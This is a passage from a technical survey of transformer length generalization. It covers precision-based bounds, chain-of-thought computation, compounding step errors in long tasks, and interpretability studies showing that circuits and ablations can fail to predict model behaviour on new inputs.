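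This result does not apply to the restricted programs of Chen and colleagues, because their comparisons have no constant terms. These programs cannot recognize (ab)*, and they cannot express exact comparisons such as #a − #b ≤ 4, which the multiplication step needs. The theorem also concerns the worst program of each size, so particular tasks can still have short bounds. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives (ab)* as an example.

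### Why fewer bits make a bound possible

When precision is fixed throughout, there is a computable bound on the sufficient length of training inputs for any number of layers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that this length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the number of bits, the vector size and the number of layers.

Testing strings up to a limited length is enough because, without positional encodings, such a transformer corresponds to an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. If two of these automata disagree on a very long string, we can run them side by side and delete every letter at which neither changes state. They still disagree on the shortened string, which has no more letters than there were state changes. The number of possible state changes is limited, so a tester only has to check strings up to that length. This shortening does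 not work for models whose counts can grow without limit, because almost every letter can change a count. The guarantee is therefore possible only because the model is too weak to compute tasks such as majority.

The exponential bound cannot be improved in general. A one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. On strings shorter than 2ᵖ letters, it behaves like a model that rejects everything. The two models first differ at 256 letters with 8 bits, at 65,536 with 16 bits and at about 4.3 billion with 32 bits.

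Testing every string up to such a length would be impossible, since there are about 2²⁵⁷ strings of up to 256 letters. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that testing only strings with a short compressed description is enough. In such a description, a letter repeated a million times takes up little space. This reduces the number of strings to test from doubly exponential to exponential in the program's size. The result applies to fixed-precision programs and to one-layer C-RASP programs.

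They use this result to explain why transformers fail even on capped parity. A program for capped parity ("an even number of a's, at most 2k") contains a list of cases that grows in proportion to k. A program for counting ("more than k a's") only has to store k, which takes about log₂ k bits. The bound on the number of training strings is therefore exponential in k for capped parity, but only polynomial in k for counting.

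In the experiment, four-layer transformers with k = 64 were trained on strings of up to 256 letters. At two to three times that length, accuracy was 98.4% on "more than 64 a's", 99.8% on a version of majority with the same minimum, and 74.2% on capped parity. A model that checked only the cap and ignored parity would score at least 75% on capped parity, because half of the test strings belonged to the language and another quarter had an even number of a's above the cap. The theory gives only an upper limit on how many examples capped parity needs, so it does not prove that a shortage of examples caused the failure. For k of 16 or more, the parity models also made errors at the training lengths.

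### When rounding makes attention sharper

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask a slightly different question. If two transformers give nearly equal outputs on short inputs, when do they stay nearly equal on long ones? Their one-layer models multiply every attention score by log n, where n is the input length. Softmax then subtracts the highest score from all the others, and rounding turns any number of size 2⁻ᵖ or less into zero. A token whose original score is γ below the highest contributes

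exp(−γ · log n) = 1/n^γ

to the softmax sum. This falls to 2⁻ᵖ when n reaches 2^(p/γ). If γ is the smallest possible gap between different scores, then from that length on, every token below the highest score gets exactly zero weight. Attention becomes a hard maximum, which averages equally over the tokens that tie for the top score. With p = 8, this happens at 256 tokens if the smallest gap is 1, and at 65,536 if it is 0.5.

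This does not contradict the proof that attention weights must spread out, because multiplying scores by log n removes the fixed limits that the proof assumes. As with Scalable-Softmax, scaling alone is enough only when the gap is large enough, here above 1. Below that, rounding is also needed. Without rounding, at 10,000 tokens and a gap of 0.5, the competitors would together outweigh the right token by about 100 to 1.

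Ordinary softmax attention has no log n factor, and floating-point formats don't round small numbers to zero so readily. Even with the factor, a gap of 1 would not produce a hard maximum in bfloat16 until the input reached nearly 10³⁸ tokens.

Under their assumptions, Izzo and colleagues prove that if two one-layer models differ by at most ε up to a certain length, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε at every length. The sufficient length is proportional to the larger of

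2^(p/γ) and W² · Δ⁷ · V⁶ · τ² / ε²

Here W measures the size of the weights, V is the number of different tokens, Δ is the period of the positional encoding, and τ is the maximum distance back at which position can directly affect the scores. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second expression by 64. For each long input, the proof constructs a short one in which the tokens that receive attention occur in nearly the same proportions. Each model gives almost the same output on the short input as on the long one, so the two models' agreement on short inputs carries over to long ones.

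The two-layer result assumes exact arithmetic and applies the log n factor only to the part of the score that depends on position. Under these assumptions, training inputs of length exponential in the size of the first layer's weights are sufficient. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, this does not contradict the uncomputability theorem, because these models limit how steeply their MLPs can respond. Encoding polynomial equations seems to require an abrupt response to tell whether two large counts are exactly equal.

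In experiments by Izzo and colleagues, the error rose with test length and then leveled off. It leveled off at a lower value when training inputs were longer, and at a higher value when the task was more complex. All the target outputs depended on averages or relative frequencies, which change little when one token is added. In this respect, these tasks are easier than ones where a single letter determines the answer.

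### More strings or longer strings?

The results so far mostly assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. Real training uses a sample, so both the number of strings and their length matter. In October 2026, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* considered both together for transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding.

The analysis again runs the automata for the target and the learned model side by side. Let C be an upper limit on how many times this pair can change state before it settles permanently. If letters are drawn at random from s symbols, each letter has at least a 1/s chance of causing the next change. A string of length K therefore reaches a final state with probability at least

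a = probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with chance 1/s

A string that gets this far is informative, because adding more letters to it cannot reveal anything new. If the learned model fits N random strings of up to K letters, then with high probability its error rate at any greater length is at most

s/(s − 1) · B / (N · a)

where B grows with the size of the two networks and with the required confidence. The table shows how quickly a changes with two symbols and a threshold C of 15.

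| String length | Chance that a string is informative | Strings per informative one | Letters per informative string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 32,768 | 491,520 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 48 | 966 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 4.7 | 118 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 1.7 | 52 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 42 |
| 60 | above 0.999 | 1.0 | 60 |

Doubling the length from 15 to 30 letters reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 19,000. Beyond about 40 letters, extra length makes little difference, and adding more strings is better. Below 15 letters, the theorem guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. The paper proves a lower bound of the same form for some tasks, so the trade-off is not just a result of loose estimates.

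To test this, the researchers trained ordinary float32 transformers on three kinds of task, which were detecting at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, detecting that all k symbols of an alphabet have occurred, and listing which tokens have followed the current one so far. They tested only the networks that reached perfect training accuracy, using strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed, and harder versions of each task needed both longer strings and more of them. Network size mattered much less than the bound suggests.

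The alphabet task shows why length helps so much. A random string of 15 letters contains all 15 symbols only about three times in a million, and it takes about 50 letters on average for all of them to appear. A model trained on short random strings may therefore never see a positive example. The researchers chose tasks where the answer depends on events that accumulate over the string, so length may help less on tasks where short strings already contain those events.

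*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites older experiments on addition that suggest a similar effect. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit numbers, but increasing the amount of training data beyond a certain point made little difference.

### What the bounds mean for trained models

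The learners in these theorems are idealized. Finding the simplest program that fits the data is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for finite automata. The joint bound covers both a learner that tries random parameter settings until one fits the training data and a learner that may pick any setting that fits. Neither uses gradient descent, so ordinary training could do better or worse.

The required lengths can also be far too long for practical use. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives two formulas for the threshold C and uses whichever result is smaller. One includes the number of available values raised to the power of the head's vector size plus one. With 8-bit numbers and vectors of length 64, that is 256⁶⁵, or about 10¹⁵⁶. The other depends on the number of layers and the vocabulary size. For 32 layers and 32,000 tokens, it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ even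 if its precision-dependent constant is 1. The paper presents its results as predictions of how the requirements grow, not as numerical estimates for real models.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* suggests that one reason trained transformers eventually fail is that they need extremely long training strings. This may be true for some tasks, but it doesn't explain failures on simple ones well. For example, in Li and Cotterell's experiment on brackets up to depth 2, a program that wrongly allows depth 3 would get "aaabbb" wrong, and that string is far shorter than the longest training strings. The training strings were long enough to rule out this mistake, yet no model was perfect on longer strings. The models' errors more likely came from solutions that were only approximately right.

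## Does writing out intermediate steps remove the limits?

Most of the models described so far had to solve tasks such as parity in a single pass through their layers. A model can instead write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering, a method called chain of thought. Large language models routinely do this on hard problems. Written steps let a transformer compute more, but they also lengthen the sequence, which spreads attention over more tokens and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

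### Parity with a running tally

A model can work out whether 1101 has an odd number of 1s by writing whether the count so far is odd or even after each digit: odd, even, even, odd. The last word is the answer. Each step depends only on the previous word and the next digit, whereas a direct answer depends on every digit.

Writing out intermediate steps adds serial computation, because each new token passes through all the layers and then becomes input to the first layer again. A 6-layer model that writes 100 tokens can carry out a calculation 600 layers deep. The written steps also act as an external memory. Small errors in the model's internal numbers disappear when it picks a token, as long as the right token still has the highest probability.

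However, after writing the 40th word, the model has to find the 41st digit, which means retrieving the k-th token. Zhu and Chiang's one-layer model did little better than guessing on this task when inputs were ten times the training length. The tally avoids a calculation that is hard for transformers to learn, but it needs a lookup that may fail on longer inputs.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes a tally that avoids the lookup. The model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is again the answer. Each step requires only the previous word and a comparison of two counts, and C-RASP can express both if it has access to neighboring positions. Models trained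 on this format worked well at up to twice the training length, while those trained on an ordinary chain failed.

### What must grow for a chain to compute anything

Theorists measure the power of written steps against the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and changes one cell of an unlimited tape at a time. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that log-precision transformers with written steps can simulate any Turing machine, using a number of written tokens proportional to the machine's running time. Without written steps, the same models can solve only problems in TC0.

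Brösamle and Eckstein compare this construction with their own and with those of Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) and Jiang and colleagues (2026). In the table, t is the longest running time that the transformer must handle, and the entries show how each quantity grows with t.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Layers | Parameters | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | log t | fixed | fixed | t |
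| Zhiyuan Li and colleagues | softmax | fixed | fixed | t(log t)² | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | t | fixed | fixed | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log log t | log t | (log t)³ | t |

In every row, either the precision or the network grows with t. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot be Turing-complete, even with written steps. The proof applies to any task whose answer keeps changing as part of the input is repeated, such as the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1. At fixed precision, rotary encodings eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so beyond some length the model cannot give every such sum its own answer. As with the theorems of view one, this length may be far greater than that of any real input.

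Qiao and colleagues also consider exact arithmetic. They show that changing one token before the last in an input of n tokens changes the output scores of an L-layer model by at most

constant · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

This goes to zero as n grows, so a model that must score the right token above the others by a fixed margin eventually fails at arithmetic. However, the transformer in this proof has no layer normalization, and layer normalization magnifies this kind of shrinking difference in Chiang and Cholak's parity construction.

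Both limits apply to one transformer working alone. Qiao and colleagues prove that fixed-precision transformers become Turing-complete as part of an agent, here meaning a loop of model calls with an external memory and simple tools for reading and writing it. They tested such a loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. One call chose the next operation, another computed it, and a tool replaced that part of the expression with the result. At 30 operators, the loop beat a single response by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because it added steps that could go wrong. These expressions are much too short for the theorem to apply, so the experiment shows that splitting up the work helps, whatever the precision.

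### Keeping each segment short

A model can also limit the length of its context by summarizing. Brösamle and Eckstein let a model write a segment of steps, end it with a summary, and continue from the summary alone. In their construction, the model's size depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how long the computation runs.

In their Sudoku experiment, a 12-layer model learned from puzzles whose full solutions took at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each. The search procedure needs the same amount of memory for every Sudoku, so the segments never had to be longer than those in training. The method would help less on problems whose working notes keep growing.

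### A limited set of symbols

Turing-completeness proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find weights that also work on longer chains. Kraus and colleagues studied this with the idealized learner from the C-RASP theorem. They proved that if the alphabet is finite and a C-RASP program can produce every token of the chain, then the whole task lies in TC0, the same limit that applies without written steps. For tasks outside TC0, the learner keeps failing at some longer test lengths, however long its training inputs become.

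Most theorists believe that two of the tasks Kraus and colleagues used lie outside TC0. One is tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, and the other is evaluating a nested formula of true and false values. A transformer can represent a chain of steps that solves either task, but the theorem is no reason to expect training to find one that works at all lengths.

Simulating a Turing machine requires two operations that don't extend well. The model has to go to an arbitrary cell of the tape, which is a lookup by position, and it has to find the latest value written there, which is the flip-flop problem. Kraus and colleagues replace both with operations that C-RASP, or a version of it extended to unlimited alphabets, can perform:

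1. Every cell gets its own label, called a signpost. The model finds a cell by matching labels, without having to know its position.
2. The chain records each change to a cell as an old value and a new one. The model works out the current value by counting changes.

Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The cell changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now holds 1. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so the model never has to find the latest one.

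With an unlimited supply of labels, this method can simulate any Turing machine, and the idealized learner eventually finds a solution that extends to longer chains. The number of written tokens is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. A real model has a finite context window, so half as many labels as the window has tokens is enough. During training, the labels start from a random point in the sequence so that training covers all of them. The index hints for addition are an earlier version of the same idea.

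Kraus and colleagues trained 6-layer models with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 or 50 symbols and tested them on inputs up to twice as long. Labels improved accuracy on longer formulas and worked on the rearrangement task up to about 1.7 times the training length. Adding the record of changes improved the rearrangement results further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, which the researchers chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse.

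The formats also helped three language models without special training: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With five worked examples in the prompt and ordinary numbers as labels, the models generally did better on formulas and rearrangements, especially longer ones. In another test, the models read code that repeatedly assigned new values to variables, and had to give the final values without writing out any reasoning. They did much better when a comment beside each line showed both the old and the new value. The models could have worked out everything in the comments from the code, so the improvement came from the format.

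### How far a learned chain extends

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what gradient descent learns, which the analysis of the idealized learner leaves open. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ = g₁(x₀)", which means that applying action g₁ to the value of x₀ gives the value of x₁. The model writes the value of each variable in turn. At each step, its attention must find the clause with the next action and the clause with the current value.

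How far the chain extends depends on the kind of action:

- **Moving the hand of a clock.** On a clock with six hours, exactly one action takes the hand from 2 to 5. A one-layer model trained on short chains provably extends to length dᶜ, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
- **Rearranging five objects.** Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move the object in place 2 to place 5. The model provably extends only to a constant multiple of the training length.

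The researchers attribute the difference to distractors, which are irrelevant clauses that happen to give the right next value. Attending to a distractor does no harm in training, so the training loss can approach zero before attention has fully settled on the right clauses. On longer problems, the extra clauses dilute that attention. The failure therefore combines two of the explanations, since training stops at a solution that is good enough for short inputs and dispersion makes that solution fail on long ones.

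In the experiments, models trained on five-step chains were nearly perfect up to 160 steps on the clock task, but their accuracy fell much sooner on the rearrangement task. Distractors probably explain at most part of this gap. If actions are equally likely, an irrelevant clause gives the right next value only slightly more often on the rearrangement task (one time in five) than on the clock task (one time in six). In the analysis, the MLP also weighted the action and the current value less evenly on the rearrangement task, which makes it harder for attention to balance the two clauses.

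Self-training extended the limit. The model trained on 5-step problems wrote out solutions to 10-step problems, which the researchers used as training data for the next stage. They repeated this at 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, although people had supplied correct solutions only for the first stage. The method works because each model is still accurate at twice its training length, so few of its solutions are wrong. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that repeated doubling can continue until the problem uses every variable name in the vocabulary. This is consistent with the finite-alphabet result, because the variable names act as labels and longer problems need more of them.

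### How small errors add up

Even if a model knows the right procedure, it may not carry out every step correctly. Suppose that each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and that a fraction c of errors is corrected before any later step uses the wrong value. The chance that n steps end correctly is then

(1 − e · (1 − c))ⁿ

For 1,000 steps this gives:

| Errors per step | None corrected | 90% corrected | 99% corrected |
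|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Correcting nine errors out of ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many, but correcting only a small fraction helps little. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recovered from 19% of its errors in tasks with many tool calls. If a model made one error per 100 steps, that recovery rate would raise its chance of completing 1,000 steps from 0.004% to only 0.03%.

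Voting can correct errors without detecting them. If a model repeats each step three times and takes the majority answer, an error rate of 1% falls to at most 0.03%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to 74%. With five votes, that chance is 99%. But this works only if the errors are independent. On a step that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, taking the majority of three answers can raise the error rate to 65%.

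### Puzzles with a known procedure

In 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, drew wide attention to such failures in large models. It used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks. Accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles grew, and giving the models the solution strategy hardly helped. Opus and Lawsen reported in a reply that the same models could write a Python function that produced the whole solution. The models could evidently produce the procedure, so the failures came from carrying it out. Another follow-up found that performance varied substantially with task design.

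Also in 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. Under the formula above, a run fails after one uncorrected error, so this effect matters mainly because it makes recovery less likely. Larger size and written reasoning let models complete more steps but did not remove the limit.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested whether errors are independent. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a separate call that contained only the puzzle's current state. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step, so voting worked well. On Checkers Jumping, where two rows of n pieces trade places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Different models had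 trouble with different steps, so a step's difficulty depends partly on the model.

Their remedy applies when repeated answers to a step disagree. The model then plans eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before, and the plans vote on the next move. The table shows how often o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping:

| Pieces in each row | Moves | One answer per step | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
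|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Looking ahead helps because a wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which prompts the model to revise it.

### Exact execution in 2026

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 open models, with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, could carry out a list of arithmetic steps without tools. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. A constant error rate per step can't explain these figures, since 63% at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95. The average combines models with very different error rates, and many failures came from missing or premature answers. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of just the latest ones.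 Models almost never gave a correct answer after a wrong one, but this measure misses errors they corrected before their first answer.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code. Exact tools did the arithmetic in 196 calls, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. On the main service, 34 runs produced a code and 21 of those codes were correct, or about one error per 400 steps. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted development runs, ended without an answer. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 62% to 20%.

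Some of the errors were systematic. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, 40 to 47, and more votes on each calculation would not restore a round that the model never starts. Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. When Pai and Xian moved the same text from the reasoning channel to the visible reply, runs usually failed within the first 24 steps. The model had probably learned to use earlier steps only when they were in the reasoning channel, so writing steps out does not guarantee that the model can use them later.

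Accuracy can also fall with depth even when all the earlier steps are correct. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time and gave them the correct earlier terms at every step. The chance of finding the next term still collapsed as the formula grew, although this happened at greater depth for frontier models than for small ones. To find each new term, the model must cancel the effects of all the earlier ones, so each step takes more work than the last. When the models could write and run code, accuracy did not collapse, even for small models.

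*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) separates two possible reasons for this. Models that wrote a program and then traced it themselves did little better than models that reasoned in ordinary language. The large gain came from running the program on a computer. A computer can run a short loop for a million steps as reliably as for ten, so the model only has to get the program right. Strong models choose to use code when they can. In *E-Bench* (2026), a set of realistic tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used code on 99% of tasks, and a single block of code could replace a long series of calls without losing accuracy.

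Code helps less when the program itself has to grow with the task. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

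## Explanations that failed on new inputs

When researchers find what looks like a correct algorithm inside a transformer, it is tempting to conclude that the model will also work on inputs far longer than the ones they studied. The argument goes:

1. On short inputs, the explanation matches the model.
2. The algorithm in the explanation is correct at every length.
3. Therefore, the model is correct at every length.

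The second statement, even if it is a theorem, is about the algorithm rather than the model's weights. The conclusion also requires that the explanation still match the model on longer inputs, which tests on short inputs cannot establish. An attention head that looks sharp among 16 tokens may spread its attention when there are thousands. Gatmiry and colleagues' models all sorted 16 numbers perfectly, but they used two different methods, and only one of these worked on longer lists. The theorems on length complexity show that a finite test can settle the question, but only if we know a limit on the size of the model's program, and the input lengths to test are often impractical.

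The first statement can also be false. A "match" usually means a high average faithfulness score on a chosen set of prompts, and that average can be high despite a good deal of disagreement.

### Simplified copies of bracket-matching models

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on correctly nested strings with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The trained models resembled an existing human-written algorithm for the task. The first attention layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

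Researchers often simplify a network's vectors before interpreting them, since a list of 32 numbers is hard to read. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most.
- **Clustering.** They replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the token with the highest score.

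The first two simplifications were based on 1,000 training strings, while the third requires no data. Each produced a copy of the model to test beside the original.

With just four dimensions, the copy made almost the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original stayed nearly perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. On strings nested more than 10 levels deep, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a copy with eight dimensions did worse at depths 11 and 12. The one-hot copies matched the original except on deeper nesting, where they were slightly more accurate than the original.

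The copies with fewer dimensions were inaccurate on typical training strings, not just on new kinds of input. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with new patterns. The copies had looked faithful on strings with familiar patterns, but that test was unusually easy because those strings had at most 30 tokens, whereas training strings could have hundreds.

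The effect also appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified copies matched these models better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest for words that had occurred earlier in the same function. For these words, simplifying a single head that was apparently part of an induction circuit cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on one of the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference.

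### Two rules that fit the same data

A simplified copy is only a stand-in for the model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined the models themselves. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets of a single type, using data that fit two different rules:

- **Counting.** Accept the string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets.
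- **Nesting.** Accept it only if, in addition, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the training data could not favor one over the other. To tell the rules apart, the researchers used 1,000 strings on which they disagree:

| String | Counting | Nesting | Where such strings occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | training |
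| ((() | reject | reject | training |
|)( | accept | reject | new test only |

The models had one to three layers and differed in the number of heads, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random starting weights and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted strings that began with an opening bracket. That shortcut would score only about 75% on familiar strings, so these models must have used another method there, and their behavior on those strings did not reveal the shortcut.

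The researchers then looked at where each head attended from the end marker. A position is a violation here if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. Some heads consistently gave violations more attention than other positions. Others, which the study calls sign-matching heads, attended to violations if the last bracket was a violation and to the other positions if it was not.

Every new test string ends with equal counts, so its last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head should therefore attend to the positions that are not violations. A quarter of these heads consistently favored violations instead, even though the description had been accurate on familiar strings. No training string both contained a violation and ended with equal counts, so training never determined what a head should do in that case, which may explain the failure.

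Ablation on familiar strings also failed to predict how the heads affected the models' behavior on new ones. The researchers erased all attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. On the new strings, the effects were large and depended on the type of head. Models with heads that always favored violations moved away from the nesting rule, which suggests that they had been using those heads to apply it. Models with sign-matching heads moved closer to the nesting rule, so those heads had been making the models follow it less. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

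Across models, the effect of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on new strings. Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but are unreliable on new ones.

The new inputs in this study have up to 40 brackets, like the training inputs, but differ in structure. The study is therefore evidence that ablation results may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. It applies to longer inputs only to the extent that they contain unfamiliar combinations, as crowded lists do in sorting.

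The result did not recur in the study's second task, either, in which 79 larger models turned statements into questions. Ablating the heads that seemed to track sentence structure changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point. In both tasks, the presence of such heads still helped predict which rule a model would follow. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues say the bracket models show that a feature can predict a model's behavior without causing it, not that this is generally the case.

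### Circuits that get the model's mistakes right

If a model fails on longer inputs, an explanation meant to cover those inputs has to account for the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether existing circuits account for such errors.

Their main example is a well-studied task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" instead of "John". GPT-2 Small, an older language model with 124 million parameters, preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The researchers took one circuit that people had worked out by hand and circuits from three automated methods, replaced everything outside each circuit with average values, and compared its choices with the model's:

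| Circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two candidate names, so when the model is wrong, a circuit either repeats its error or gives the right answer. The hand-built circuit was right on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. It still had a faithfulness score of 0.956, and it agreed with the model on almost 99% of all prompts, because the model makes so few errors.

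Adding omitted heads to the circuit recovered much of what it lacked. A search for such heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, found 63 additions that raised the share of the model's errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts. The circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

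Some of the restored heads read the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". When Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read with what they would have read from "snack", the extended circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of 137 recovered errors. In the usual explanation, the circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. That algorithm doesn't use the object, yet the object sometimes determines the model's answer.

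At the checked length, a circuit that leaves out an influence that matters on one prompt in a hundred still matches the model almost as closely. If that influence grew with length, the model would give more and more wrong answers while the circuit kept giving right ones. The study did not vary length, so this risk is untested.

Some circuits do reproduce the model's errors. On a Python documentation task, one circuit found by automated search reproduced 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers. Errors also tend to be close calls, which almost any disturbance can flip. When the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap between how often circuits reproduced each shrank in several multiple-choice settings, but it remained for every circuit in the name task. Giving errors half the total weight during one automated search raised the share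 of errors that the circuit reproduced from 9% to 37%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 99% to 91%.

### How an intervention changes the context

Ablation can also mislead because replacing everything outside a circuit gives the circuit's own heads and MLPs inputs they would not receive in normal use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* calls this context distortion.

Circuit A can reproduce the model's answers better than circuit B and still get a lower faithfulness score. This can happen when one of A's heads is sensitive to a signal from outside the circuit, because replacing that signal distorts A's output distribution and leaves B's almost unchanged. To see how often such reversals occur, the paper compared circuits of equal size from four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained models. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse circuit got the higher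 faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In these pairs, the worse circuit was usually only slightly less accurate at reproducing the model's behavior, by 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

The choice of replacement signal can matter far more. In a separate experiment on comparing years, the researchers made new versions of a known circuit by swapping randomly chosen connections for the same number of others, then ranked the versions by faithfulness. For the same circuits, 4.4% of pairs were in the wrong order when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and 53.4% were when the replacements were zeros.

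The most direct evidence for context distortion comes from partly undoing it. The researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. However, the search could try up to 50 sets per pair, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit would not have computed. The paper's standard for which circuit was better also involved replacing parts of the network.

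The same sensitivity could matter on longer inputs. If a head relies on outside signals that change with length, its behavior at length 16 does not reliably predict its behavior at length 64, even in the intact model. These experiments could not detect such a change. For example, all the Python prompts had 41 tokens, and all the name prompts used the same order of names.

### From a list of parts to a rule

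Researchers often use such narrow sets of prompts because of how they find circuits. A typical automated method scores every connection in the network on each prompt, averages the scores over all prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to treat position when averaging, and neither produces a rule for prompts of other lengths.

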